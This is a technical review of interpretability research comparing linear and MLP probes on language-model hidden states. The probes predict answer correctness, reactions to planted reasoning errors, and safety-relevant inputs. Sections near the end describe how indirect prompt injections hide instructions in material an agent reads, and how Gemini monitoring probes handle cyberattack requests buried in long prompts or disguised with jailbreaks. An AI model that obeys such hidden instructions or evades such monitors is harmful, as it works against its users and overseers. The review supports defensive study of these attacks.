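The sampling error is about 0.02, too small to explain the MLP's lower score here. At high effort, the MLP did worse than a baseline that used only question length. An MLP can represent any linear probe, so its low score must come from limited data or poor training.

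Both are likely. The MLP had more than 700,000 weights but only 640 training questions. The labels were also coarse, because five samples per question allow only six possible success rates. For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the researchers drew 50 samples per question, and the two probes scored similarly. On the smaller model, the MLP scored 0.65 and the linear probe 0.64. On the larger model, the MLP scored 0.61 and the linear probe 0.64.

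Coarse labels can't be the whole reason, because the MLP also trailed the linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B when the label was how difficult the question is for people. There the MLP scored 0.77 to 0.80 and the linear probe 0.83 to 0.84, while on the Qwen models the two were within 0.02 of each other. Something about GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states may make an MLP harder to train. Their scale could be the cause, since the paper does not mention standardising the hidden states.

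### Unstable results on code and small models

On programming problems, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports an even larger gap in the linear probe's favour. The probes predicted whether at least one of five programs passed the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. For the 7B version, the scores were 0.90 and 0.89.

The two models solved similar shares of the problems, 14% and 15%, and a baseline using only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 0.86 for the smaller model. An MLP could probably learn a signal that a word-based baseline can detect, so a failed training run or an error in the table is a better explanation than how the 3B model stores the information. With 458 training problems, the MLP had only about 64 successes to learn from. In the other four code entries, the MLP trailed by 0.01 to 0.08.

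On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, the MLP had an average AUROC of 0.75 and the linear probe 0.68 when the researchers took a single answer to each mathematics question. When they took the most common of five answers, the MLP did worse than the linear probe, with 0.77 against 0.85. The model's most common answer was right on only one of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, so AUROC on that dataset depends only on where a probe ranks that question. The linear probe ranked it above 27 of the other 29. If the MLP ranked it seven places lower, that would account for the whole 0.08 difference in the average. With single answers, the model got no AIME 2025 question right, which leaves AUROC undefined, so the average must have left out that dataset or used other questions.

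Across the 15 rows of the main results, which cover mathematics and code, the MLP was ahead in three, level in one and behind in 11. The evidence that a hidden layer helps before the model starts to write amounts to a handful of test questions.

### The effect of data size

Several of these results come from small training sets, and *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* offers a rough test of how much that matters. Its probes read hidden states from six models, either after a mathematics question alone or after the question and one answer option. On one dataset, the probes identify the misconception behind a wrong option, such as rounding down instead of up. On the other, they identify the main concept a question requires, such as probability or simple interest.

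| | Misconceptions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 565 | 15,384 |
| Different questions | 391 | 3,846 |
| Classes | 23 | 25 |
| Linear probe, macro-F1 | 0.31 to 0.39 | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| MLP minus linear probe | −0.024 to +0.012 | +0.007 to +0.032 |
| Comparisons in which the MLP scored higher | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The pattern is consistent with a hidden layer needing more data to be useful. Individual differences on the misconceptions dataset are weak evidence because scores there varied by up to 0.09 across the five cross-validation folds. The consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence, although the 12 comparisons on each dataset are not independent because they use the same questions.

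Besides size, the datasets differ in their questions and labels, and the concept task is evidently much easier. The number of examples also overstates the difference in size. All the wrong options for a question carry the same concept, so when the probe reads the question alone, the 15,384 examples are 3,846 hidden states repeated four times each. The second dataset is 27 times larger by number of examples but only about ten times larger by number of questions.

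Training differed too. The researchers trained the MLP for 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 160 updates on the smaller dataset and 3,860 on the larger. Some of the MLP's improvement may come from those extra updates.

The MLP's average lead of 0.022 in macro-F1 on concepts may also be partly due to the linear probe's penalty. The researchers used logistic regression with C = 1 on both datasets, which makes the penalty relatively weaker on the larger one. A stronger penalty might have reduced the lead, as it did in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

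Training both probes on random subsets of the concept data, from a few hundred questions up to the full set, would isolate the effect of dataset size, but the study did not do this. It tested linear probes on whether an option was correct but gives no MLP scores for that label.

### Reactions to a planted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, probed Gemma 2 9B in the middle of its reasoning, at a point where they had planted an error. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they might change "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12". The model could ignore the error and still reach the right answer, point out the error and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

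The probes predicted which of these would happen. Jia and Mu concatenated the hidden states from three tokens around the altered step and reduced the result from 10,752 numbers to 128 principal components. They then trained logistic regression and an MLP with 256 hidden units. They used 2,000 continuations and kept those from the same question on the same side of each split.

With all three outcomes as labels, the MLP reached 75.3% accuracy at its best layer, and the linear probe was consistently about 7 points behind. When the probes only had to predict whether the model would ignore the error, both were about 80% accurate. The third task, predicting whether the model would follow the error, is the closest to predicting correctness, because following the error means a wrong final answer. The MLP outperformed the linear probe on this task between layers 10 and 30 and reached 86.2%, but the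 paper does not give the size of the gap.

Class weighting may account for much of this. Jia and Mu trained the linear probe with balanced class weights, which make each example of a rare outcome count for more, but they mention no such weights for the MLP. Balanced weights usually lower accuracy when one outcome dominates, and in this sample the model ignored the error in 67% of cases.

Suppose the model follows the error in 20% of cases, and a probe estimates a 30% chance that it will do so in a particular case. Without weights, the probe predicts that the model won't follow the error and is right in 70% of such cases. Balanced weights make each example of following the error count four times as much as each example of not following it, which raises the probe's estimated odds from 0.43 to 1.71. With the same information, the probe then predicts that the model will follow the error and is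 wrong in 70% of these cases.

This would also fit the differences between labels. The weights have little effect for "ignored", which covers two-thirds of the sample and so has fairly balanced classes, but they matter more for "followed", which covers less than a third. AUROC would largely avoid the problem, but the paper reports it only for the linear probes (0.85 for ignoring the error and 0.78 for following it).

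The three-way labels are also noisy. Another language model, Claude Haiku, helped assign them, and its choice between "ignored" and "corrected" depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. Two people labelled 500 continuations, and their agreed labels matched the study's 76% of the time on the three outcomes and 96% of the time on whether the model had followed the error. The same MLP design had reached 99.9% on an earlier set of labels based partly on keywords, because the keywords also appeared in some of the planted errors. Part of the MLP's gain on the newer labels could likewise come from learning which kinds of planted error Claude Haiku tends to call "corrected". A fair test would give both probes the same class weights and report AUROC for the label that means a wrong answer.

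### More tokens instead of more layers

All the linear probes above read either one hidden state or a few neighbouring ones. Reading a whole sequence is another way to make a probe more powerful, and it need not involve a hidden layer. One method is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form, it computes

a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t) + b

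where h_t is the hidden state at token t, and q and v are learned lists of weights. The first line gives every token a share of the attention, and the shares add up to 1. The second line takes the weighted sum that a linear probe would compute at each token and averages these sums using the shares.

If q · h is 10 for one token and 0 for 999 others, that token receives 96% of the attention, compared with 0.1% under a plain average. If there is only one token, it receives all the attention, and the probe is an ordinary linear probe. An attention probe is therefore nonlinear only in how it weights tokens. It has no hidden layer and cannot find an exclusive-or pattern within a single hidden state.

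In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They trained attention probes to predict the model's final answers to general-knowledge questions with four options, whether or not those answers were right. For training, they used the model's reasoning up to randomly chosen points. They then tested the probes at every position on 528 new questions and averaged the results.

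| Probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88.0 |
| Linear probe on one hidden state | 31.9 |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.2 |

The gap of 56 points is much larger than any difference that a hidden layer makes in the studies above. According to Boppana and colleagues, the gap arises because the model's leaning toward an option shows up at particular tokens and is not copied to every later one, so a probe that reads an arbitrary token usually misses it. The linear probe did slightly better near the end of the reasoning.

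This fits the success of linear probes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their probes also read one hidden state, but always at the end of a chunk that had just produced an answer. Extra tokens matter less when the researcher already knows which position to read. When Jia and Mu removed any one of their three token positions, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points.

Tuning may have widened the gap. Boppana and colleagues tried nine settings for the attention probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88.0%, and then trained the linear probe with the best setting, which may not suit a linear probe. Attention probes can also be unstable. On a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probes for most layers failed, which Boppana and colleagues suggest may be a training problem.

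They interpret the random-label result as evidence that the attention probe reads out information instead of working out the answer itself. The control is too weak to show this because, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, it gives a probe nothing to memorise and reuse on the test questions. A score near chance is therefore guaranteed unless the training and test data overlap, so the result mainly rules out such an overlap.

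The experiment shows that comparing a nonlinear probe over a whole sequence with a linear probe on one token is not a fair test of depth. Two further probes, neither of which Boppana and colleagues report, would separate the effects. An MLP on the same single hidden states would show whether a hidden layer can recover anything the linear probe misses. A linear probe on the average of all the hidden states would show how much of the 56 points comes from including more tokens and how much from learning which ones to use.

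## Tests on data unlike the training data

In regular use, a probe will be applied to questions, wording and documents that differ from its training data. Five papers test probes on such data, and their results together show no consistent gain or loss from adding a hidden layer.

### What a validation set cannot show

Researchers usually draw the validation set from the same dataset as the training set, so a quirk that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Suppose a hidden state contains two clues to correctness. The first reflects the model's knowledge and agrees with the label 80% of the time on every dataset. The second reflects how people wrote one dataset and agrees with the label 90% of the time there but 50% elsewhere.

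If the clues are otherwise independent, the best rule on that dataset adds their log-odds, which are ±1.39 for the first clue and ±2.20 for the second. The second clue's log-odds are always larger in size, so the rule always follows that clue. Its accuracy is 90% in validation and 50% on any other dataset. A larger validation set would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

The medical questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* contain a real cue of this kind. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the right and wrong answers and tended to make the right ones longer. Word count alone separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten answers, but only 0.52 on a second set of exam questions in their original wording.

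In the two-clue example, a linear probe and an MLP fail equally because the misleading rule is a weighted sum. In other cases, a hidden layer could hurt by letting the probe use misleading clues that a linear probe cannot read. It could also help if the clue that holds everywhere is nonlinear. New data may also fall where few training examples constrained the MLP's rule, whereas a linear probe has a single rule that all the training data helps to set.

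### Trivia probes on unfamiliar questions

Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes only on TriviaQA, then tested them on the same models' answers to questions from HaluEval and PopQA. For each probe, they used the layer already chosen on TriviaQA.

| Test data | Model | MLP | LDA | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Gemma 2 2B | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.703 (LDA) |
| HaluEval | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.633 (logistic regression) |
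| HaluEval | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.671 (difference of means) |
| PopQA | Gemma 2 2B | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.558 (LDA) |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.661 (LDA) |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.573 | 0.595 | 0.672 (difference of means) |

The MLP beat every linear probe in five of the six settings. Its lead was clear for Gemma on both datasets and for Llama on HaluEval. The other two leads, 0.007 and 0.016, were about the size of the sampling error, and tuning LDA's shrinkage halved the larger one. The tests used the same four-class labels as the training data, so any advantage those labels give an MLP carries over to them.

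The exception is Qwen on PopQA, where the MLP's AUROC fell from 0.79 in validation to 0.57, while difference of means rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Difference of means had the lowest validation score of the four probes, so nobody choosing by that score would have picked it. LDA, the best linear probe in validation, beat the MLP by only 0.022 on PopQA.

Across the three models, the MLP outperforms LDA by an average of 0.075 on TriviaQA, 0.052 on HaluEval and 0.030 on PopQA. The advantage may shrink as the questions become less familiar, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

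Bhandari and colleagues point to a problem with the PopQA labels. Many questions contain ambiguous names, and models often respond by asking for clarification, which the text matching counts as an error. Such requests made up 15.6% of Qwen's responses on PopQA but about 1% on TriviaQA, so the probes' training data contained few of them. Llama's share on PopQA was higher, at 21.7%, but its MLP still led slightly, so clarification requests are probably not the whole explanation. The choice of layer might also matter, since Qwen's MLP read layer 20 and its linear probes read layer 11.

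### Changes of style, specialty and exam

The medical study changed one feature of the data at a time. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They had Claude rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet writing. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

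Logistic regression averaged 0.775 on the new textbook-style questions and 0.095 less on the other styles. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 0.037 higher than logistic regression on average across the 16 combinations of model and style. The researchers report scores by style only for an earlier version of the test, whose unfamiliar styles included reworded training questions.

| Style | Logistic regression | MLP | Gain |
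|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.027 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.011 |
| Clinical notes | 0.704 | 0.743 | 0.039 |
| Casual | 0.723 | 0.738 | 0.015 |

The gain averages 0.022 on the three unfamiliar styles, slightly less than on textbook prose. The hidden layer therefore seems to help a little on both familiar and unfamiliar styles, without making the probe more robust to a change of style. Only one of the 16 gains, an increase of 0.059 for Llama 3 8B on clinical notes, is large enough that the confidence intervals do not overlap.

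When the style changed, the difference-of-means score fell by 0.075 and the logistic regression score fell by 0.095. Difference of means had started about 0.02 lower, so both averaged about 0.68 on the unfamiliar styles. On clinical notes, difference of means scored 0.070 higher than logistic regression. The researchers suggest that the penalty in logistic regression tied the probe too closely to textbook prose.

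The penalty on the logistic regression was more likely too weak than too strong. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink toward zero and their direction approaches the difference of means, for the same reason that gradient descent from zero weights starts in that direction. A stronger penalty would therefore have made the two probes more alike.

Validation can mislead because the measured drop depends on the data used to choose the layer. The drop was 0.095 when the researchers chose the best layer separately for each style, using test data in that style, but 0.160 when they chose one layer using textbook data alone.

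When logistic regression was trained on seven specialties, its AUROC was only 0.031 lower on eight others. AUROC fell more on questions from different exams. It dropped by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where it averaged only 0.56. The comparison with the MLP covers only the four styles, so it doesn't show whether a hidden layer would help with the largest of these shifts.

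That large drop may have occurred because the probe partly depends on how Claude words right and wrong answers, including how long it makes them. In further tests on 100 MedMCQA questions, rewriting the questions to resemble MedQA's, with the answers unchanged, left AUROC at 0.56. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, AUROC rose to 0.73.

### Reworded statements

Haller and colleagues asked whether hidden states still separate true from false statements after a superficial change of wording. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on held-out statements with the same alteration. The experiment therefore measures whether a new probe can still read the information, not whether an existing probe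 transfers.

They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token. They then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means the probe's AUROC falls faster as the wording becomes more unusual.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: linear, MLP | Llama 3.1 70B: linear, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46, −0.43 | −0.98, −1.53 |
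| TruthfulQA | −0.42, −0.46 | −2.14, −2.22 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87, −0.77 | −1.42, −1.77 |
| MMLU | −1.89, −1.76 | −3.35, −5.30 |

(The paper's main text swaps the two True-False slopes for the 8B model.) Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so the units are unclear and only the relative sizes are informative.

Haller and colleagues tested ten models. For the two Gemma 3 models, seven of the linear probe's eight slopes are zero with a standard error of zero. In those cases, the probe must have had almost the same AUROC on every version, most likely because it failed to train and performed at chance.

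Across the other eight models, the MLP has the steeper slope in 19 of 32 comparisons and the linear probe in 11, with two ties. Only three of the differences are more than twice their combined standard error, all on the True-False statements, and in each the MLP's score falls faster. That doesn't necessarily make the MLP worse on unusual wording, because a probe that starts with a higher AUROC can fall further.

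When the wording was unfamiliar, the linear probe's and the MLP's scores usually fell at similar rates. This counts against one possible benefit of depth, that an MLP can still read the signal when unfamiliar wording changes it from a linear form to a nonlinear one. If that were the only change, the linear probe's score would have fallen while the MLP's held steady.

Negation had almost no effect on either probe in this experiment. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that MLPs trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. The two findings are compatible, because hidden states can still separate true from false negated statements even if a probe trained without negation fails on them. Linear probes can also fail on negation. In the medical study, logistic regression gave a probability near zero to a correct answer stating that a drug was "not likely" to have caused a patient's symptoms.

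### Hidden instructions in agents' data

Two papers test probes for security threats instead of correctness. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest material an agent had received contained such an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

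Dong and colleagues trained probes on eight combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The linear probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using the test results.

Even so, a hidden layer could improve these scores only slightly, by at most 0.066 for the lowest-scoring model. Dong and colleagues report that performance on new combinations stayed strong when they varied the probe architecture.

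Their experiments with smaller training sets show that linear probes can also learn shortcuts. With few examples, AUROC on the training data rose quickly while AUROC on the new combinations lagged behind. The gap narrowed as they added examples.

### Long prompts and pooling

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained and validated most of their probes without long prompts, then included prompts of around 900,000 tokens in the tests. To make the long attack prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

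Mean pooling, which averages the scores of all the tokens, dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage whether a linear probe or an MLP produces those scores. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 9 and every other token scores −1. The average is 4 if the prompt has 100 other tokens, but −0.999 if the prompt has 900,000 tokens in total. For the longer prompt's average to reach zero, the harmful tokens would have to score 8,999 each, and training on short prompts gives an MLP no incentive to produce such high scores.

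One alternative keeps the linear probe's weights but replaces the mean with a moving average:

e₁ = 0.5s₁, then eⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5eⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the linear probe's score for token j. The final score is the highest value of e in the prompt, so a short harmful passage can trigger the probe no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. The researchers' MultiMax design passes each hidden state through a small MLP and computes several weighted sums of the result at every token. It then takes the highest value of each sum across the tokens and adds these values together. They report that it handled long prompts better than mean-pooled MLP probes. Another of their designs computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

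| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| MLP with attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| MLP with MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| MLP with attention, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| MLP with attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

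The last column covers all nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Pooling matters more than depth for finding attacks in long prompts. Changing only the pooling cut the linear probe's miss rate from 99.1% to 1.7%, while the probe that combined an MLP with ordinary attention still missed 87.9% of attacks. The same change cut the linear probe's miss rate from 70% to 3% on short attacks disguised with known jailbreaks.

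Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because each additional token is another chance for the probe to make a mistake. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the cutoff, 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm. Averaging over ten-token windows reduces this problem, since one unusual token is less likely to trigger an alarm. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

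The table doesn't isolate the effect of a hidden layer, because the MLP probes also pool differently from the linear ones. Another possible problem is that the linear probes were undertrained. When the researchers used the same training setup on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in an earlier study. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the scores were 0.67 and 0.99. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

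They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. For the MLP with attention, that version had a test error of 3.5%, while the lowest test error among the 100 was 1.8%. For the mean-pooled linear probe, the corresponding errors were 6.2% and 6.1%. An MLP can thus reach several solutions that have similar validation errors but different errors on new kinds of data.

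Pooling can have the same effect without a hidden layer. When pooling used the highest moving average, the selected linear probe had an error of 8.6% and the best had 4.7%. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the selected probe closer to the best.

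## When better validation scores do not improve the task

Suppose a language model writes four answers to each question. Half of the questions are easy, with three correct answers each, and half are hard, with only one. A probe perfectly distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, but it can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. It scores every answer to an easy question 0.75 and every answer to a hard one 0.25.

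This probe is perfectly calibrated, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it classifies 75% of the answers correctly. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The correct answer comes from an easy question with probability 3/4, and the incorrect one comes from a hard question with probability 3/4, so the correct answer scores higher 9/16 of the time. The scores tie another 6/16 of the time, so the AUROC is 9/16 + 3/16 = 0.75.

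The probe gives all four answers to a question the same score, so using it to pick one means choosing at random. That choice is right 75% of the time on easy questions and 25% on hard ones, or 50% overall, which is no better than choosing without the probe.

A probe with worse validation scores can do better at this task. Suppose it flags 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, however hard the question is. Its accuracy is 60% and its AUROC is 0.60. Choosing at random among the flagged answers, or among all four if the probe flags none, gives a correct answer 59% of the time.

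AUROC over all answers misses this because very few of its comparisons are between answers to the same question. With 500 such questions, 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers form a million correct-incorrect pairs, but only 1,500 of them (0.15%) pair answers to the same question. A hidden layer could therefore raise a probe's AUROC substantially by estimating question difficulty better, without changing which answers the probe picks.

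Knowing the difficulty helps with other tasks. If the model may decline half of the questions, the first probe raises accuracy on the rest from 50% to 75%. Whether a better validation score is useful depends on which answers the task requires comparing.

### Difficulty and correctness in a real model

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both kinds of comparison using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin sampled four answers from the model to each of 1,164 artificial logic questions and used linear probes to predict from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether it would be correct. The test covered only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

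| Probe's input | AUROC over all answers | Correct answer scores higher within a question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

The first two probes are equally good by AUROC. However, question features such as proof length can't separate two answers to the same question, because they are identical for both, and token probabilities alone barely separate them. Combining the inputs raised AUROC by 0.05 but did not improve the probe's ability to tell apart two answers to the same question. This comparison uses 73 pairs, so the difference between 74% and 69% could be chance, but the gap between 74% and 52% is much larger.

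A simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked the correct answer higher in 75% of the pairs, so the hidden states were not the only source of this signal.

### Training a probe to compare answers

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also rewards a probe for estimating difficulty. In the opening example, giving every answer a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the probe that detects only difficulty lowers it to 0.56. A pairwise ranking loss gives no such reward. It takes a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, with scores s₁ and s₀, and computes

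log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₀)))

Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels, so the difficulty probe's loss stays at log 2, or 0.69. For a linear probe, the difference in scores is w · (h₁ − h₀), so anything the two hidden states have in common also cancels.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) compared these losses on a task where the probe picks the best of eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Their probe is a small Transformer with about two million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. They trained it on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, changing only the loss between versions. They computed AUROC separately for each problem that had both correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the results.

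| Dataset | Loss | AUROC within problems | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Cross-entropy | 0.687 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K | Pairwise ranking | 0.718 | 85.9 |
| MATH-500 | Cross-entropy | 0.587 | 66.6 |
| MATH-500 | Pairwise ranking | 0.620 | 66.9 |

On GSM8K, the ranking loss raised accuracy by 2.0 points, or about 17 of the 819 test problems. On MATH-500, it raised AUROC slightly more than on GSM8K but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, or about one of 350 problems, which is well within the variation between training runs.

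The ranking loss does not determine the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question leaves the loss unchanged. A probe trained this way may choose well among answers but still need recalibration before anyone can use it to decide whether the chosen answer is trustworthy.

### Why a better ranking may not change the choice

Even an AUROC computed within questions can be a poor guide to selection, because it compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, while selection depends only on the top-ranked answer. If each question has one correct answer and seven incorrect ones, a probe that always ranks the correct answer second has an AUROC of 6/7, or 0.86, but never selects it. A probe that ranks the correct answer first on half of the questions and last on the rest has a mean AUROC of only 0.5, yet it selects correctly 50% of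 the time.

On many problems, the probe's choice also cannot affect accuracy, because all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. If only 10% of problems have both right and wrong answers, a probe that goes from 60% to 70% correct on those problems raises overall accuracy by one percentage point.

Li and Zhu report an extreme case with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. When they limited the probe's input to hidden states from the final answer, leaving out those from the reasoning, AUROC within problems rose from 0.672 to 0.884, but best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. The accuracies look like averages over three runs on 100 problems, so the gain would be less than one problem per run.

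They also varied the size of the probe. The simplest design, DeepSet, passes each step's hidden state through an MLP and averages the results. It has 0.4 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the standard Transformer. Each cell below gives DeepSet's result first and the Transformer's second.

| Dataset | Model | AUROC within problems | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.670, 0.670 | 85.8, 85.6 |
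| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 0.615, 0.638 | 92.3, 92.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.635, 0.682 | 94.8, 95.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 0.652, 0.649 | 95.9, 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.591, 0.597 | 74.8, 76.5 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 0.586, 0.560 | 86.5, 85.8 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.595, 0.577 | 86.6, 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B | 0.568, 0.537 | 87.9, 87.9 |

The Transformer raised AUROC by an average of 0.017 on GSM8K and lowered it by the same amount on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points on both. The larger probe therefore made no reliable difference to the choice of answer, even on GSM8K, where it ranked answers better. Since DeepSet already contains an MLP, the experiment does not show how a linear probe would have done.

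### Selectors that use no hidden states

A probe can also beat random selection but do no better than a simpler method. Kirin tested a linear probe on 39 logic questions for which Ouro-RLTT's four answers included at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of them, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, was correct on 35.

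The selector did so well because many answers were unfinished. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had no conclusion that a program could extract, and such answers counted as incorrect. In 26 groups, avoiding unfinished answers was enough to guarantee a correct choice. Only five questions were left to gain, so a deeper probe could hardly have shown an advantage.

Kirin then resampled until every question had four finished answers. On the 32 held-out questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the surface selector 24 times. Random picks would be correct 20.7 times on average. The probe may be better, but a lead of three questions is too small to tell.

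Li and Zhu compared their probe with simple rules for choosing an answer, such as picking the shortest or the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The baseline for each of 16 combinations of model and dataset was whichever rule did best there. The probe did better in 12, tied in two and did worse in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. This comparison favours the rules, since nobody would know in advance which would do best. Even so, the result leaves little room for a more complex probe to improve on a simpler one.

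Similar problems can make a probe look good at tasks other than selection. Kirin used a probe to decide which of several slightly altered copies of a computation to continue. On tasks not used in training, the probe kept the copy with the best final answer in 96 of 99 decisions. But across all tasks tested, 93% of the altered copies ended with the same result as the copy they came from, so almost any rule would have kept a good one.

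### Thresholds and calibration

A rule that compares a probe's score with a fixed threshold needs calibrated probabilities, which a good AUROC does not guarantee. If a probe overestimates the log-odds of every answer by 1, its ranking, and therefore its AUROC, stays the same, but a rule that accepts answers scored 0.85 or above will accept some with a true probability of only 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues measured such a case when they moved probes between datasets. All the probes were linear and read hidden states from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. On AIME problems, a probe trained on AIME had an AUROC of 0.80 and an expected calibration error of 0.10. A probe trained on logic puzzles had a similar AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31. Choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore favor the logic-puzzle probe, even though its calibration error was about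 three times as high.

Their early-stopping experiment used the same model on MATH problems. After each intermediate answer, the probe estimated the probability that the answer was right, and reasoning ended once the estimate passed a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Reduction in tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6 | 0 |
| Stop at 0.90 | 88.6 | 19 |
| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2 | 24 |

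The loss of 0.4 points at the lower threshold corresponds to two problems in a test set of 500. Zhang and colleagues also tested a baseline that stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers. The baseline got 82.5% of problems right, while the probe got 87.4% with a threshold of 0.8 and about the same number of tokens, so the probe's score clearly carries useful information. Their grid search had selected a linear probe for this model and dataset, and they did not repeat the experiment with an MLP.

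In early stopping, some mistakes also matter far more than others. If the probe scores a correct answer too low, the model continues and usually wastes only some tokens. If it scores an incorrect answer too high, reasoning ends there and the answer is wrong. The model produced about seven intermediate answers per problem, and each is another chance for the more serious mistake. If six incorrect answers come first and each independently has a 5% chance of passing the threshold, reasoning stops on one of them 26% of the time. Validation accuracy would barely reflect this problem because it weights every intermediate answer and both kinds of mistake equally.

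Poor calibration is often easy to correct. Platt scaling replaces a probe's raw score s with σ(as + c) and fits a and c on validation data. If a is positive, the scores keep the same order. An overfitted MLP often gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so an MLP could do worse than a linear probe at early stopping only because nobody recalibrated it. Recalibrating both probes, or choosing a separate threshold for each on validation data, would make the comparison fair.

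Calibration alone cannot improve the choice among answers, because Platt scaling does not change which answer scores highest. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration improves both early stopping and selection. Their main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The Brier score improves when the probabilities better match how often answers are correct, and also when the probe better separates right from wrong answers, but only better separation can improve selection.

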